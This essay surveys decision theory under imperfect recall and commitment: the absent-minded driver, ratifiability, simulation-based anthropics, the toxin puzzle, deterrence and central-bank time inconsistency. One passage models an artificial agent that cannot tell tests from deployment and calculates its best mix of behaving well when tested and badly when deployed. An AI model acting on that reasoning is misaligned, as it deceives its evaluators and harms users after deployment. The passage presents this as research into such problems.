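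The figure of 1.8 is misleading, though, because the credence of 3/5 is based on the driver having continued with probability 2/3 at any earlier exit. A driver who always reasons like this would have switched to 1/3 at the first exit, and would average only 1. If he allows for this, his credence in being at the first exit rises to 3/4, and the same calculation now gives 1/2 as the best probability of continuing. The only plan this reasoning would not lead him to change is to continue with probability 4/9. It is worth about 1.19, less than the plan he made in the bar.

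If the driver has no way to randomise, he can't settle on either action. Having planned to continue, he thinks each exit equally likely, so exiting is worth 2 and he wants to exit. But if he is the sort of driver who exits, he can't have passed an exit already, so he must be at the first one and should continue. Piccione and Rubinstein think the paradox is strongest here, because a decision-maker may not have a coin to toss.

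### Controlling one exit at a time

Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997), in *The Absent-Minded Driver*, deny that there is any inconsistency. They argue that a driver at one intersection can determine what he does there, "and not at the other intersection" (quoted in Piccione and Rubinstein's reply to their critics, *The Absent-Minded Driver's Paradox*, 1997). In the review above, he chose q for both intersections at once. In their view, he should instead take his behaviour at the other intersection as given and decide only what to do now.

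Suppose he continues with probability 2/3 at the other exit, whichever that is. The two acts are then worth:

- Exit now: 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6
- Continue now: 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6

Neither act is better than the other, so he has no reason to depart from his plan of continuing with probability 2/3.

Piccione and Rubinstein had included this calculation in their original paper, with thanks to Aumann, but they don't accept that it is the only correct way to reason. They ask why the driver should treat a change of mind as a one-time event with no bearing on his next decision, when he will face that decision in identical circumstances. They also describe a driver who has handed the choice to a program. At each exit he can let the program carry out its plan, or have it erase itself and install another that will continue with a different fixed probability from then on. This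 driver does control both exits. If the program's plan is to continue with probability 2/3, the alternative is 1/3, and he believes he has always accepted the program's plan before, then replacing it has an expected payoff of 1.8, compared with 1.6 for keeping it.

But the case for replacing the program depends heavily on that belief. A driver disposed to replace the program would do so at the first exit and never receive the offer again. He could then infer from the offer that he was at the first exit, where keeping the program is worth 4/3 and replacing it is worth 1. So a driver who is sure he replaces programs wants to keep this one, even though he would want to replace it if he were sure he keeps them.

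Aumann and his colleagues' reply seems right when the driver stands for an organisation, an interpretation that Piccione and Rubinstein credit to Isbell. Head office gives the same instruction to a different employee at each exit, and the employees can't communicate. If one employee departs from the instruction, that doesn't change what the other would do. For a single forgetful person, the answer depends on whether a resolution made at one exit would last until the next, which the description of the problem leaves open.

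### Ratifiable policies

The plan that passes the one-exit-at-a-time test is ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if an agent who otherwise follows it can't gain by departing from it once. More exactly, every act the policy gives positive probability must have the highest in-the-moment value. The agent calculates this value using the credences the policy implies and assuming that it follows the policy at all other times.

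Piccione and Rubinstein prove that the best plan always passes this test, in any decision problem with imperfect recall, provided that the agent sets its credences by counting visits, as the driver did. The driver's case shows why. If his plan is to continue with probability p, he makes 1 + p visits to exits on an average night. His credence is therefore 1/(1 + p) for the first exit and p/(1 + p) for the second. Continuing rather than exiting gains him 4 − 3p at the first and loses him 3 at the second, so his expected gain is

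[(4 − 3p) − 3p] / (1 + p) = (4 − 6p) / (1 + p)

The numerator is the slope of V, so if a small change in p can't raise the ex ante value, the agent at an exit can't gain by changing its act either. In larger problems too, counting visits makes the in-the-moment comparison proportional to the slope of the ex ante value.

A ratifiable policy need not be optimal, because the expected payoff can be flat, or slope away from the best policy, at other policies. Piccione and Rubinstein describe an agent who chooses left or right, forgets the choice, and chooses again. Suppose two lefts yield 1, two rights yield 2, and anything else yields 0. Always choosing right is best, but always choosing left is also ratifiable, because changing only one choice lowers the payoff from 1 to 0.

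A ratifiable policy can even be the worst one available. *Decision Making under Imperfect Recall*, by Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues (2026), includes the test function 16x²(1 − x)², which we can turn into a game by letting x be the probability that an agent chooses left. The agent chooses left or right four times without knowing how often it has already chosen. It wins 16 if it chooses left, left, right, right, in that order, and nothing otherwise. If it tosses a fair coin each time, it wins one game in sixteen, for an average of 1. If it always chooses left, it never wins. But a single "right" among three lefts doesn't win either, so the agent can't gain by changing any one choice, and the policy is ratifiable.

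There may also be no ratifiable policy. A driver who can't randomise will want to exit if his policy is to continue, and to continue if his policy is to exit.

### Counting visits or counting journeys

The theorem depends on how the driver assigns credence to his location. He could keep the probability he assigned in the bar to each complete journey and divide it equally among the exits that journey reaches, instead of counting visits. Under the best plan, one journey in three ends at the first exit, and the other two reach both exits. His credence in being at the first exit is then 1/3 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 2/3, compared with 3/5 when he counts visits.

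Philosophers call these rules thirding (counting visits) and halfing (dividing journeys). The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, in which a coin toss determines whether experimenters wake someone once or twice, and the person can't remember any earlier waking. On waking, a thirder gives a probability of 1/3 to the coin result that leads to one waking, and a halfer gives it 1/2.

With a credence of 2/3, continuing is worth 5/3 and exiting only 4/3, so the best plan is no longer ratifiable. But halfing does suit a driver who treats his present act as evidence of what he does at the other exit, as an agent who follows EDT would. This driver compares whole plans, and since halfing leaves the probability of each journey unchanged, each plan has the same value at the exit as it had in the bar. The combinations work out as follows:

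| How the driver assigns credence | What he takes to vary | Probability of continuing | Ex ante value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts visits | Only the present act | 0.67 | 1.33 |
| Counts visits | The whole plan, past and future | 0.53 | 1.28 |
| Divides journeys | Only the present act | 0.74 | 1.32 |
| Divides journeys | The whole plan, past and future | 0.67 | 1.33 |

So neither rule for credence is right or wrong for planning purposes until we know which decision theory goes with it.

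Piccione and Rubinstein have no firm view about which rule is correct, but they show that halfing exposes an agent to a losing series of bets. Suppose a coin toss determines whether a driver passes one exit or two. At every exit, someone offers him a bet that pays $1.10 if this is the one-exit road and costs $1 if it isn't. A halfer thinks the two roads are equally likely, so he accepts. But he loses $2 on the two-exit road because he bets twice, so he loses an average of 45 cents per trip. A thirder gives the one-exit road a probability of 1/3 and declines.

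Under thirding, probabilities can change when no new information arrives, an odd consequence that Aumann, Hart and Perry (1997) discuss in *The Forgetful Passenger*. In the bar, the driver gives himself a 1/3 chance of ending up in the disastrous area. At an exit, he puts it at 3/5 × 1/3, or 1/5, because he reaches only one exit on nights that end in disaster and two on other nights. The value of the trip rises from 4/3 to 1.6 for the same reason. If someone offered him 1.5 to abandon the trip, he would accept in the bar and refuse at every exit.

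### Believing that one may be the simulation

An agent with a perfect memory can also be unsure where it is. If Newcomb's predictor forecasts by simulating the agent, the agent can't tell whether it is the real one or the simulation. If it is the simulation, its choice causally determines whether the opaque box is filled. With a credence of one half in each, an agent who follows CDT finds that one-boxing is better by 0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000, or $499,500. A credence of just over one in a thousand that it is the simulation would be enough to favor one-boxing.

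Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, ask how far this idea extends. In one example, a predictor is right only 75% of the time. The agent can model the predictor as tossing a coin, then filling the box at random on heads or simulating the agent on tails. A thirder then assigns a 1/3 probability to being the simulation, which makes one-boxing better by about $333,000. The predictor need not work this way, as long as the model gives the right probabilities.

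The same approach gives a new reason to pay in the counterfactual mugging. Suppose that when the coin lands heads, the predictor simulates an agent who sees tails. An agent who sees tails and takes this evidence into account then has a credence of one half that it is in the simulation and the coin actually landed heads. The expected value of paying is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100, or $4,950, which is also the ex ante value of the policy.

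Other agents may depend on this one in more complicated ways. Cooper and colleagues imagine twins, Dorothea and Theodora, who have robbed a bank and must each cooperate by staying silent or defect by testifying. Theodora makes her decision twice, with a drug erasing her memory in between, and counts as cooperating only if she does so both times. Dorothea gets 3 if both cooperate, 5 if only Theodora does, 0 if only Dorothea does and 2 if neither does. She thinks that if she cooperates with probability p, Theodora will cooperate on each awakening with probability

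F(p) = 1/6 + 2p² − (4/3)p³

This is exactly what would happen if Theodora ran three simulations of Dorothea each time, then did what most of them did with probability 5/6 and the opposite with probability 1/6. There would be six simulations in all and one real Dorothea, so Dorothea has a credence of 6/7 that she is a simulation. If she follows CDT with this credence, she has three ratifiable policies:

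| Dorothea's probability of cooperating | Ex ante value |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
| About 0.36 | 1.68 |
| About 0.88 | 2.19 |

The table includes both the best and the worst of all possible policies. Changing Dorothea's credences makes the best one permissible under CDT, but CDT doesn't require her to choose it over the other two.

Cooper and colleagues find that the conditions for this kind of result depend on the function F that links the agent's policy to the behaviour of others:

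- A finite number of simulations can reproduce F exactly only if F is a polynomial that one can write with non-negative coefficients in the probabilities of the agent's acts. The function 4p(1 − p) fails, because it requires certain cooperation when p is 1/2 and certain defection when p is 0. However many simulations of a coin-tossing agent someone runs, they might all defect, and would then look just like simulations of an agent who always defects.
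- If F is continuous, meaning that it has no jumps, simulations can approximate it as closely as one likes. Some sequence of ratifiable policies for the approximate problems then approaches the best policies for the real one.
- If F is differentiable, meaning that it has a well-defined slope everywhere, the agent needs no explicit simulations. It can weight its credence in being each part of the world by how strongly that part responds to small changes in its policy. Every ex ante optimal policy is then ratifiable.
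- If F has jumps, there are problems in which no reasonable assignment of credences makes the best policy ratifiable. "Reasonable" here means that the agent gives some credence to being any exact copy of itself that might exist, and none to being in a situation that can't arise.

The agent must also be able to randomise, and the others must randomise independently each time they act.

It is less clear whether an agent should believe any of this. Cooper and colleagues suggest that an agent should perhaps identify with anything certain to behave as it does, whether or not the thing is literally a simulation. But the credences aren't unique. In a second version of the story, Dorothea takes a drug that makes her act at random a fifth of the time, and F involves a square root. One of their methods then gives her a credence of 1/3 in being herself and another gives her 1/6, and both permit the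 best policy. Ordinary beliefs about where one is don't usually leave this much room for choice. The credences look more like weights chosen to make the in-the-moment calculation match the slope of the ex ante value.

The ex ante value is also evidential, since it includes everything the agent's policy is evidence for, even a forecast made before the agent was born. Anyone who rejects one-boxing when the forecast was made that early has no reason to want credences that permit one-boxing.

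### Finding the best plan

The driver's best plan can be found with one line of calculus, but larger problems of the same kind can be very hard to solve. The probability of any complete path through a decision problem is a product of the agent's own choice probabilities and some fixed chances, so a plan's ex ante value is a polynomial in those choice probabilities, such as 4p − 3p² for the driver. Tewolde and colleagues explain that, conversely, the problem of maximising a polynomial whose variables are probabilities can be turned into a decision problem with imperfect recall.

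To maximise 2x²y − 3xyz, for example, let a fair coin pick one of the two terms. If the coin picks 2x²y, the agent faces decision x twice and decision y once, without knowing which term is in play or whether it has faced x before. The agent gets 4 if it always chooses "left". If the coin picks −3xyz, the agent faces each decision once and loses 6 if it always chooses "left". The payoffs are double the coefficients because each term comes up half the time.

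Maximising polynomials is hard in general, and so is finding the best policy. Even deciding whether some policy reaches a target value, or every policy falls short of it by a fixed margin of less than 1/8, is NP-complete. This means no known method is fast on every such problem, and most computer scientists think none exists. Approximately ratifiable policies are much easier to find, because a program can start with any policy and adjust its probabilities until no small change helps.

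Tewolde and colleagues built 61 test problems of three types, the largest with about 23 million decision and outcome points. Some are random, and others resemble Battleship played by an agent that remembers its hits but forgets its misses, as a medical system might have to forget patients it had found unsuitable. In the third type, someone tests an artificial agent in simulation before deploying it, and the agent can't tell simulation from deployment.

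The simplest testing problem shows what the agent has to weigh. Suppose the tester runs a first test with probability 4/5 and, if the agent passes, a second with probability 4/5. In deployment the agent gets 10 for behaving badly and 1 for behaving well, but it gets nothing if it behaves badly in a test. If it behaves well with probability g, its expected payoff is

(0.2 + 0.16g + 0.64g²)(10 − 9g)

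where the first bracket is its chance of reaching deployment. Its best policy is to behave well about 55% of the time, for a payoff of 2.43. Always behaving badly is worth 2 and is also ratifiable, since passing one test is little use to an agent that will probably fail the next.

Gurobi, a commercial solver that guarantees the best policy if it finishes, finished on only 28% of the 61 problems. The faster methods look only for ratifiable policies, but on six of the smaller testing and Battleship problems where Gurobi established the optimum, they all reached it too, usually in under a second rather than minutes. Forms of regret matching, which favours acts that would have done better than the agent's past choices, performed best overall. They usually beat ordinary gradient methods, which take small steps in the direction that increases the value, and were often orders of magnitude faster.

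The fast methods did worse on the random problems. On three of these, with 24,000 to 42,000 points, Gurobi ran out of time, but the best policy it had found by then still beat the typical result of every other method. In one case, its policy had a value of 0.72, while the other methods' typical results were at most 0.68.

Tewolde and colleagues also constructed problems on which the fast methods fail. In the game that rewards left, left, right, right, unless regret matching starts at exactly one half, it overshoots on its first step and ends up always choosing left or always choosing right, for a payoff of 0. Gradient methods find the best policy if they start close enough to it. On another function, (xᵏ − 0.1)²/0.1, both kinds of method can get stuck at x = 0, where the value is 0.1, even though the value at x = 1 is 8.1. If k is 10, this happens from about 79% of starting points.

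## The toxin and the central bank: plans that are costly to carry out

The absent-minded driver loses nothing by following his best plan, because continuing and leaving are worth the same to him when he is at an exit. Other plans benefit the agent early and then require an act that only does harm. Once the agent has the benefit, it has no obvious reason to carry out the act, and philosophers disagree about whether the plan's value gives it one.

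*The Toxin Puzzle* (Kavka 1983) gives the standard example. A billionaire shows a woman a vial of toxin that would make her painfully ill for a day but do no lasting damage. He will pay her $1,000,000 tomorrow morning if, at midnight tonight, she intends to drink it tomorrow afternoon. A brain scanner that she trusts will check whether she does. The money will reach her account hours before she is due to drink the toxin, and she may keep it even if she then changes her mind and doesn't drink.

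Suppose that avoiding the illness is worth $10,000 to her. What she ends up with depends on how she makes decisions:

| Way of deciding | Intends to drink at midnight? | Drinks? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does whatever is best at each moment, and knows this about herself | No | No | $0 |
| Makes a plan and keeps to it | Yes | Yes | $990,000 |
| Intends to drink, then unexpectedly changes her mind | Yes | No | $1,000,000 |

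The last way would be the most profitable, but she can't plan it. If at eleven o'clock she is planning to change her mind after midnight, she doesn't intend to drink. Newcomb's predictor forecast an act, whereas the scanner only reads her present intention. It would pay her even if she was certain to back out, as long as she didn't know that she would.

In Kavka's story, her relatives look for a way round this. Her son, a Pentagon strategist, suggests that she sign everything she owns over to a political party she dislikes if she fails to drink, or hire a hitman to kill her. Her daughter, a lawyer, finds that the contract forbids outside incentives, hypnosis and deliberate forgetting. She can still try willpower, but gritting her teeth and repeating that she will drink doesn't seem to help. Kavka argues that an intention is a disposition to act, based on reasons for acting. The prize gives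 her a reason to intend to drink the toxin, but no reason to drink it. Beliefs have a similar limit, since nobody can come to believe that it is raining just because someone offers to pay them.

Lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare (2009) distinguish two premises in this debate. The "linking principle" is that it is rational to intend an act only if one expects that doing it will be rational. The "standard view" is that whether an act is rational depends on how the agent ranks the options when acting. Someone who accepts both must conclude that the woman can't rationally form the intention, so she loses the million.

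### A threat that nobody would gain by carrying out

Kavka had already found the same difficulty in nuclear deterrence. *Some Paradoxes of Deterrence* (Kavka 1978) describes a nation that believes only a sincere intention to retaliate will prevent its rival from attacking, because spies or leaks would expose a bluff. If the attack came anyway, retaliating would kill many millions of innocent people, set back the world's recovery and perhaps produce enough fallout to end the human race. The nation would then have conclusive moral reasons not to retaliate.

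Retaliation can score very differently as a policy and as an act. For illustration, suppose an attack does 100 units of harm, retaliation adds 80, and a sincere intention to retaliate cuts the chance of attack from 50% to 1%. The expected harm is then 0.01 × 180 = 1.8 under a policy of retaliating and 0.5 × 100 = 50 under a policy of not retaliating. After an attack, however, retaliating adds 80 units of harm and prevents none.

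Two of the three paradoxes Kavka draws from such cases matter here. The first is that it can be right to form an intention to do something that one knows would be wrong. Most moralists have assumed the opposite, which he thinks is natural because intentions usually matter only through the acts they lead to. But a deterrent intention also affects what other people do, and if it works, the act never happens. The second is that a rational and morally good agent can't form the intention, even when forming it would be right. An agent who doesn't treat the conclusive reasons against retaliating as conclusive isn't moral, and one who does but is still disposed to retaliate isn't rational.

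The agent facing blackmail wanted to be the kind that refuses to give in to threats, while this nation wants to be the kind that carries them out. In both cases the act is costly, and the policy is useful because of how others respond to it. In *Nuclear Intentions*, Dworkin (1985) says writers on deterrence disagree about what this implies. Kavka and Lewis treat the threat and its execution as separate questions. Gauthier and Dworkin hold that if making the threat is legitimate, carrying it out needs no further justification.

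### Letting the plan supply the reason

Gauthier (1994) keeps the linking principle and rejects the standard view. *Assure and Threaten* starts with two farmers whose crops ripen a week apart. Both do better if they harvest the two fields together than if each works alone. But the farmer whose crops ripen first is about to retire to Florida, so once his own harvest is in, helping his neighbour would be work with no benefit to him. He is a poor liar, and his neighbour is a good judge of sincerity. If at each moment he does whatever is best from then on, he can't sincerely promise to help. His neighbour therefore doesn't help him, and each harvests alone.

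Gauthier concludes that the farmer is wrong about his reasons. We can set out the argument in steps:

1. The farmer's aim is that his life go as well as possible.
2. His way of deliberating affects his life through the acts it selects, and also through the acts it makes possible, such as giving a sincere assurance.
3. A way of deliberating is rational if using it serves his aim best when both effects count.
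4. An act is rational if a rational way of deliberating supports it.

Helping the neighbour is then rational, although the farmer loses something by it and gains nothing further. Step 3 resembles Greene's proposal to compare decision theories by their results. Step 4 is the controversial step, because it applies the verdict on the procedure to the single act.

By the same reasoning, the woman should drink the toxin. Gauthier asks his critics to imagine that she could spend the night strapped to a couch, with a tube in her mouth and a time lock that releases the toxin at eight in the morning. If the donor accepted this as showing her intention, most people would think the million worth it. Making up her mind to drink would get her the same money without the night on the couch, so it must be at least as sensible. A critic can agree and still say that she can't make up her mind to drink, because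 drinking is irrational. Gauthier answers that on the critic's account a rational person has to get around her own rationality, and that we should prefer an account on which she doesn't. The couch example shows that commitment is valuable, which Kavka never doubted. But it can't show that drinking would be a rational decision, because the couch leaves her with nothing to decide in the morning.

Edward McClennen reaches a similar conclusion in his theory of resolute choice. A resolute agent settles on the best plan it can carry out, and later ranks its options by that plan instead of evaluating them afresh. The MIT notes raise the worry that this understates the agent's ability to choose when the time comes, treating it like a machine locked into its plan.

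Michael Bratman defends a weaker view in *Planning and the Stability of Intention*. People have limited time for thinking and need to coordinate with each other, so their intentions are useful only if they don't keep reconsidering them. Bratman judges habits of reconsideration by their consequences and lets the good habits govern particular cases. He restricts this approach to avoid "rule-worship", J. J. C. Smart's term for obeying a rule when one can see that breaking it would do more good.

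For an agent who does reconsider, Bratman adds a no-regret condition, which requires that at the end the agent would be glad to have stuck to the plan and would regret not having done so. Suppose someone resolves to stop after two glasses of wine and then wants a third. Tomorrow he will be glad if he stopped and sorry if he didn't, so it can be rational to keep the resolution even though he would now rather have the wine. Drinking the toxin fails this test, because by tomorrow night the woman will have the million whether or not she drank, and drinking will only have made her ill.

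The condition distinguishes weakness of will from the toxin case, which Gauthier's principle does less easily. But it doesn't get her the money. A defender of the plan will also ask why her regret should be about the drinking, when she could look back on the whole episode and be glad she is the sort of person who drinks. Whether she should care about the drinking or the whole episode is the original dispute over whether to score the act or the policy.

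### Rational irrationality

Derek Parfit accepts the standard view without Bratman's addition. He thinks we can have good reason to make ourselves act irrationally, but that the acts are still irrational. His main example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) comes from the economist Thomas Schelling. A robber orders a man to open his safe and threatens to shoot his children one by one. The robber will probably kill the whole family whether or not the man opens the safe, because they could identify his car. The man has a drug that makes people very irrational for a short time. He takes it, says that he loves his children and that the robber should therefore kill them, and begs for more when the robber tortures him. Threats no longer work on him, so the robber has nothing to gain by staying.

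Taking the drug was clearly rational. Gauthier replied that the crazy behaviour was rational too, since it convinced the robber. In Parfit's *Bombs and Coconuts, or Rational Irrationality* (2001), the robber sees the man take the drug and knows what it does, so the behaviour itself achieves nothing. While the drug lasts, the man burns his manuscripts because he wants to preserve them. This act comes from the best disposition he could have at that moment, so step 4 of Gauthier's argument implies that it is rational, which is very hard to believe.

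Gauthier might limit his principle to certain dispositions. Parfit tests three ways of stating it:

- (A) It is rational to act on a disposition if we acquired it because we reasonably believed that it would make our lives go better.
- (B) It is rational if we still have reason to believe that acquiring it made our lives go better.
- (C) It is rational if we have reason to believe that having it now is making our lives go better.

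His test case has two people on a desert island who can't deceive each other. One has a bomb and has made himself a threat-fulfiller, someone who always carries out his threats. He enslaves the other with his threats, until the other makes himself a threat-ignorer and threatening him becomes pointless. Then, in a careless moment, the first man threatens to blow them both up unless he gets a coconut.

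Under (A), it is rational for the man to keep the coconut and die. Gauthier at first accepted this, but later moved to (B), which avoids the result because becoming a threat-ignorer has turned out badly for the man. Parfit then adds to the example that this disposition once saved the man's life, and that a rescue party has just landed on the beach. Becoming a threat-ignorer has therefore been good for him overall, so under (B) he should still keep the coconut and die, even though rescuers are nearby.

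(C) has no such implication, since the disposition has become a liability. But (C) also removes the farmer's reason to help. Trustworthiness benefits him while he and his neighbour are making their agreement, but once his crops are in, he would do better without it unless he is negotiating another deal. The toxin case is similar. The woman has her money by ten in the morning, and after that the disposition to drink can only make her ill for a day. So if a principle is weak enough to allow the man to hand over the coconut, it seems too weak to require the woman to drink.

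Parfit also argues against inferring that a theory of rationality is true from the fact that believing it would benefit us. Suppose we start with the ordinary self-interest theory, and it implies that we would do better to believe Gauthier's. Shelly Kagan pointed out that if the self-interest theory is true, Gauthier's must be false, because the two conflict, and if the self-interest theory is false, its implications are no evidence for anything. Gauthier later dropped that starting point, but Parfit thinks he still confused reasons for wanting to hold a belief with evidence for it. If a demon rewarded people for believing that only someone called Bertie in a pink bow tie can act rationally, the belief would still be false even though holding it would benefit them.

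Gauthier also argues that we can't consistently accept a policy and reject the acts it requires. Parfit replies that the policy requires only the disposition. The toxin case fits his reply well, because the billionaire pays for the intention and the drinking contributes nothing. We can want someone to be the kind of person who will drink the toxin, and still regard the drinking as an unwelcome side effect.

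The two philosophers agree about which disposition to acquire. Parfit says they differ only about whether the resulting acts are rational. This difference may still matter in practice for a person, because someone who thinks drinking the toxin is irrational may be unable to form the intention to drink it without a hypnotist. It matters less for a programmer, who can install the disposition in a program even if the program would classify the resulting acts as irrational.

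### What Gauthier gave up

By 1994 Gauthier had narrowed his view and held that an agent should honour a commitment only if doing so leaves it better off than if it had made no commitment. Drinking the toxin meets this condition, since it leaves the woman with $990,000 and she would otherwise have nothing. Someone who offers $100 for an object he could have had for $50 should still pay, as long as the object is worth more than $100 to him. But someone who has foolishly promised to attend a trivial meeting just before a vital interview may stay away.

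Threats normally fail the test. In Gauthier's example, two farmers share the upkeep of a lane, and one threatens to let it decay if the other stops helping. A ruined lane would be worse for the farmer making the threat than maintaining it alone. If the threat fails, carrying it out would leave him worse off than if he had never made it, so he shouldn't carry it out. He can foresee this, so he can't sincerely make the threat. Gauthier says this argument undercuts his earlier defence of nuclear deterrence.

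The test also rules out some useful promises. Suppose the retiring farmer's life is worth 5 to him if he works alone. If he and his neighbour help each other, it has an 80% chance of being worth 8 and a 20% chance of being worth 0. Promising to help and keeping the promise whatever happens has an expected value of 0.8 × 8, or 6.4. But if he is unlucky, keeping it leaves him with 0 instead of 5, so by the new test he should break it. The most he can sincerely promise is to help if things go well. His neighbour gets 10 if they help each other, 0 if she helps and he doesn't, and 9 if she stays at home. His conditional promise is worth only 0.8 × 10, or 8, to her, so she stays at home.

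The farmer's difficulty resembles the counterfactual mugging, where paying is part of the best policy before the toss but only loses money after the coin lands tails. An agent that had committed itself to pay would also fail Gauthier's test after tails, because it would have lost nothing without the commitment. His test therefore supports keeping to a plan that has left the agent better off, but not to one that was a good gamble and lost.

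Gauthier still tries to justify some costly retaliation by evaluating general policies. A firm may have a policy of retaliating whenever a competitor cuts prices. If the policy has gained it $10 million overall and one act of retaliation costs $1 million, the firm is still better off than if it had never had the policy, so he thinks it should retaliate. This view is close to Parfit's version (B), so the coconut case is a problem for it too. The firm could keep the $10 million and save the $1 million by not retaliating, just as the man on the island could keep the benefits of his past defiance and still hand over the coconut.

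Even a general policy can't justify what Gauthier calls an apocalyptic threat, one that would bring utter disaster on the person who carried it out. The nuclear threat in the invented example cuts the expected harm from 50 to 1.8, but no gains from other threats could make up for the harm of 180 from carrying it out. A rational agent therefore can't sincerely make that threat, even when making it would be best. Gauthier concedes that no account of reasons can ensure that an agent who acts on them does best as judged from every point in time.

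### A central bank that would gain by surprising people

A similar conflict arises in economic policy, even though no brain scanner or infallible forecaster is involved. In *Rules Rather than Discretion*, Kydland and Prescott (1977) argued that a government's best plan can be one it would later want to abandon. Economists call such a plan time inconsistent. According to the scientific background to their Nobel Prize (2004), the problem affects choices such as tax rates and monetary policy instruments.

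A small model shows how it works. Let π be the year's inflation in per cent, and πᵉ the inflation that people expected when they agreed their wages. Inflation does harm, and the harm grows faster as inflation rises. But if prices rise by more than people expected, wages turn out low compared with prices, so firms hire more workers. The bank wants to minimise the loss

L = ½π² − b(π − πᵉ)

where b is the value of each point of surprise inflation. Let b be 4. The bank chooses π after people have agreed their wages, so it takes πᵉ as given. A little more inflation then adds harm at the rate π and benefit at the rate 4, and the best choice is 4% whatever people expected.

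| | People expected 0% | People expected 4% |
|---|---|---|
| Bank chooses 0% | 0 | 16 |
| Bank chooses 4% | −8 | 8 |

The numbers are losses, so −8 is a gain. Choosing 4% is better by 8 in either column, just as taking both boxes was better by $1,000 whatever the predictor had done. But people can work this out too, so they expect 4%, the bank delivers it, and the loss is 8. If they believed a rule of zero inflation and the bank kept to it, the loss would be 0. Once they believed the rule, though, the bank would gain 8 by breaking it once.

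The bank doesn't have to be greedy or incompetent for this to happen. In *"Rules vs. Discretion" After Twenty-Five Years*, Stokey (2003) stresses that Kydland and Prescott found the problem even in a society of identical households. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Robert Barro and David Gordon (1983) point out that surprises can't happen systematically when people understand the bank's incentives. People in the model therefore suffer the harm of inflation every year without ever getting the benefit of surprise.

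This answered an old argument for discretion, under which the bank decides afresh each time. Before 1977, as Fischer (1988) explains, discretion seemed to dominate any rule, because a bank that was free to choose could always adopt the policy the rule prescribed. In the model, a bank with discretion can choose zero inflation, but it can't choose what people expected. If they expected 4%, choosing zero gives a loss of 16. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural-Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1981) describes discretion as a kind of rule that guarantees nothing about the future.

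Money and Banking's *Time Consistency* gives further examples from taxation and bank regulation. A government has good reason to promise low taxes on factories, but less reason to keep the promise once investors have built them. A regulator wants banks to believe that it will never rescue them, but may prefer a rescue once a large bank is failing.

### Binding the bank

A government can try to take the choice away from whoever would gain by breaking the rule. In 1989 New Zealand passed a law that made price stability the main task of its central bank and required the governor and the finance minister to agree on a public target. Britain's government gave the Bank of England control of interest rates in 1997 but kept the right to set the inflation target. The treaty that established the euro forbids the European Central Bank from taking instructions from governments. These reforms came from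 experience of high inflation as well as from the theory.

Kenneth Rogoff suggested in 1985 that a government should appoint a central bank governor who dislikes inflation more than the public does. If the governor minds it twice as much, the first term of the loss doubles for him and he chooses 2% inflation instead of 4%. People expect 2%, and the public's loss falls from 8 to 2. This is like Schwarz's proposal to give an agent a taste for defying blackmailers. The governor does what is best by his own preferences at each moment, and the government benefits from a policy it couldn't have stuck to on its own.

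In 1993, Alberto Alesina and Lawrence Summers found that industrial countries with more independent central banks had lower average inflation, without slower growth or higher unemployment. This fits the model, but the evidence has several weaknesses. Adam Posen argued that countries where powerful groups oppose inflation tend to have both low inflation and independent central banks, so independence may do little by itself. In 1992, Alex Cukierman, Steven Webb and Bilin Neyapti found that legal independence was associated with lower inflation in industrial countries but not in developing ones. In developing countries, inflation was higher where governors changed more often, though high inflation can also lead to a governor's dismissal. Marta Campillo and Jeffrey Miron reported in 1997 that independence explained little of the variation in inflation once they controlled for other differences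 between countries, such as openness to trade.

Central bank independence also doesn't prevent inflation that has other causes. In 2022, inflation passed 10% in both Britain and the euro area after energy prices jumped.

The theory of binding also has a problem. Bennett McCallum argued in 1995 that a contract for the central banker only moves the temptation to the government, which has to enforce the contract and would also gain from surprise inflation. The hitman in Kavka's story is a better binding device, provided that nobody can bribe him.

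### Shocks that the rule leaves out

A rule that ignores events can be worse than no rule. Milton Friedman proposed increasing the money supply by the same percentage every year. According to Uneasy Money, an economics blog, if people suddenly want to hold more cash, the fixed rule leaves them short of it, and the economy has to adjust to a disturbance that the policy caused.

We can add shocks to the model by letting b vary. Suppose b is 9 in slumps, when extra hiring is most valuable, and −1 in booms, when the economy is overheating and a surprise does harm. Slumps and booms are equally likely, so the average is still 4. People agree on wages before they know which is coming.

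| Policy | Inflation in a slump | Inflation in a boom | What people expect | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero inflation always | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 |
| Discretion | 9% | −1% | 4% | −4.5 |
| Governor who minds inflation twice as much | 4.5% | −0.5% | 2% | −7.4 |
| Best rule that responds to shocks | 5% | −5% | 0% | −12.5 |

Discretion now does better than the fixed rule, because being free to respond to slumps and booms reduces the expected loss by more than higher average inflation raises it. If b varied by only 3 points either side of its average, discretion would have an expected loss of 3.5 and the fixed rule would do better. The two do equally well when b varies by 4 points either side.

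The best rule beats both, however large the swings are. It responds to shocks as discretion does, but with inflation 4 points lower each time, so people expect none on average. The bank would still like to break the rule, because at the time it would always prefer the extra 4 points. Unforeseen shocks are therefore no reason to score single acts instead of policies, since a policy can assign an act to every observation. But they do make the best policy hard to write down, because someone has to anticipate each kind of shock and the public has to be able to see that it has happened. Otherwise, the bank could falsely announce a slump every year.

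### Reputation and plain resolve

A bank that faces the same choice every year can also keep its promises out of concern for its reputation. Suppose that if it breaks a promise, people expect 4% the following year and then trust it again. Let δ be the weight that the bank gives to next year's loss compared with this year's. Breaking a promise of zero gains the bank 8 now and costs it 8δ later, so it breaks the promise if it cares at all less about next year. But it can keep a less ambitious one. If it promises inflation of r, breaking the promise gains ½(4 − r)² and costs δ(8 − ½r²), so the lowest promise it will keep is

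r = 4(1 − δ)/(1 + δ)

With δ at 0.9 this is about 0.2%, and with δ at 0.5 it is about 1.3%. In Barro and Gordon's 1983 paper, inflation likewise ends up between the ideal rule and discretion, and is closer to discretion the more the bank discounts the future. The length of the punishment also matters. If people never trusted the bank again, it would keep a promise of zero inflation whenever δ was at least 0.5.

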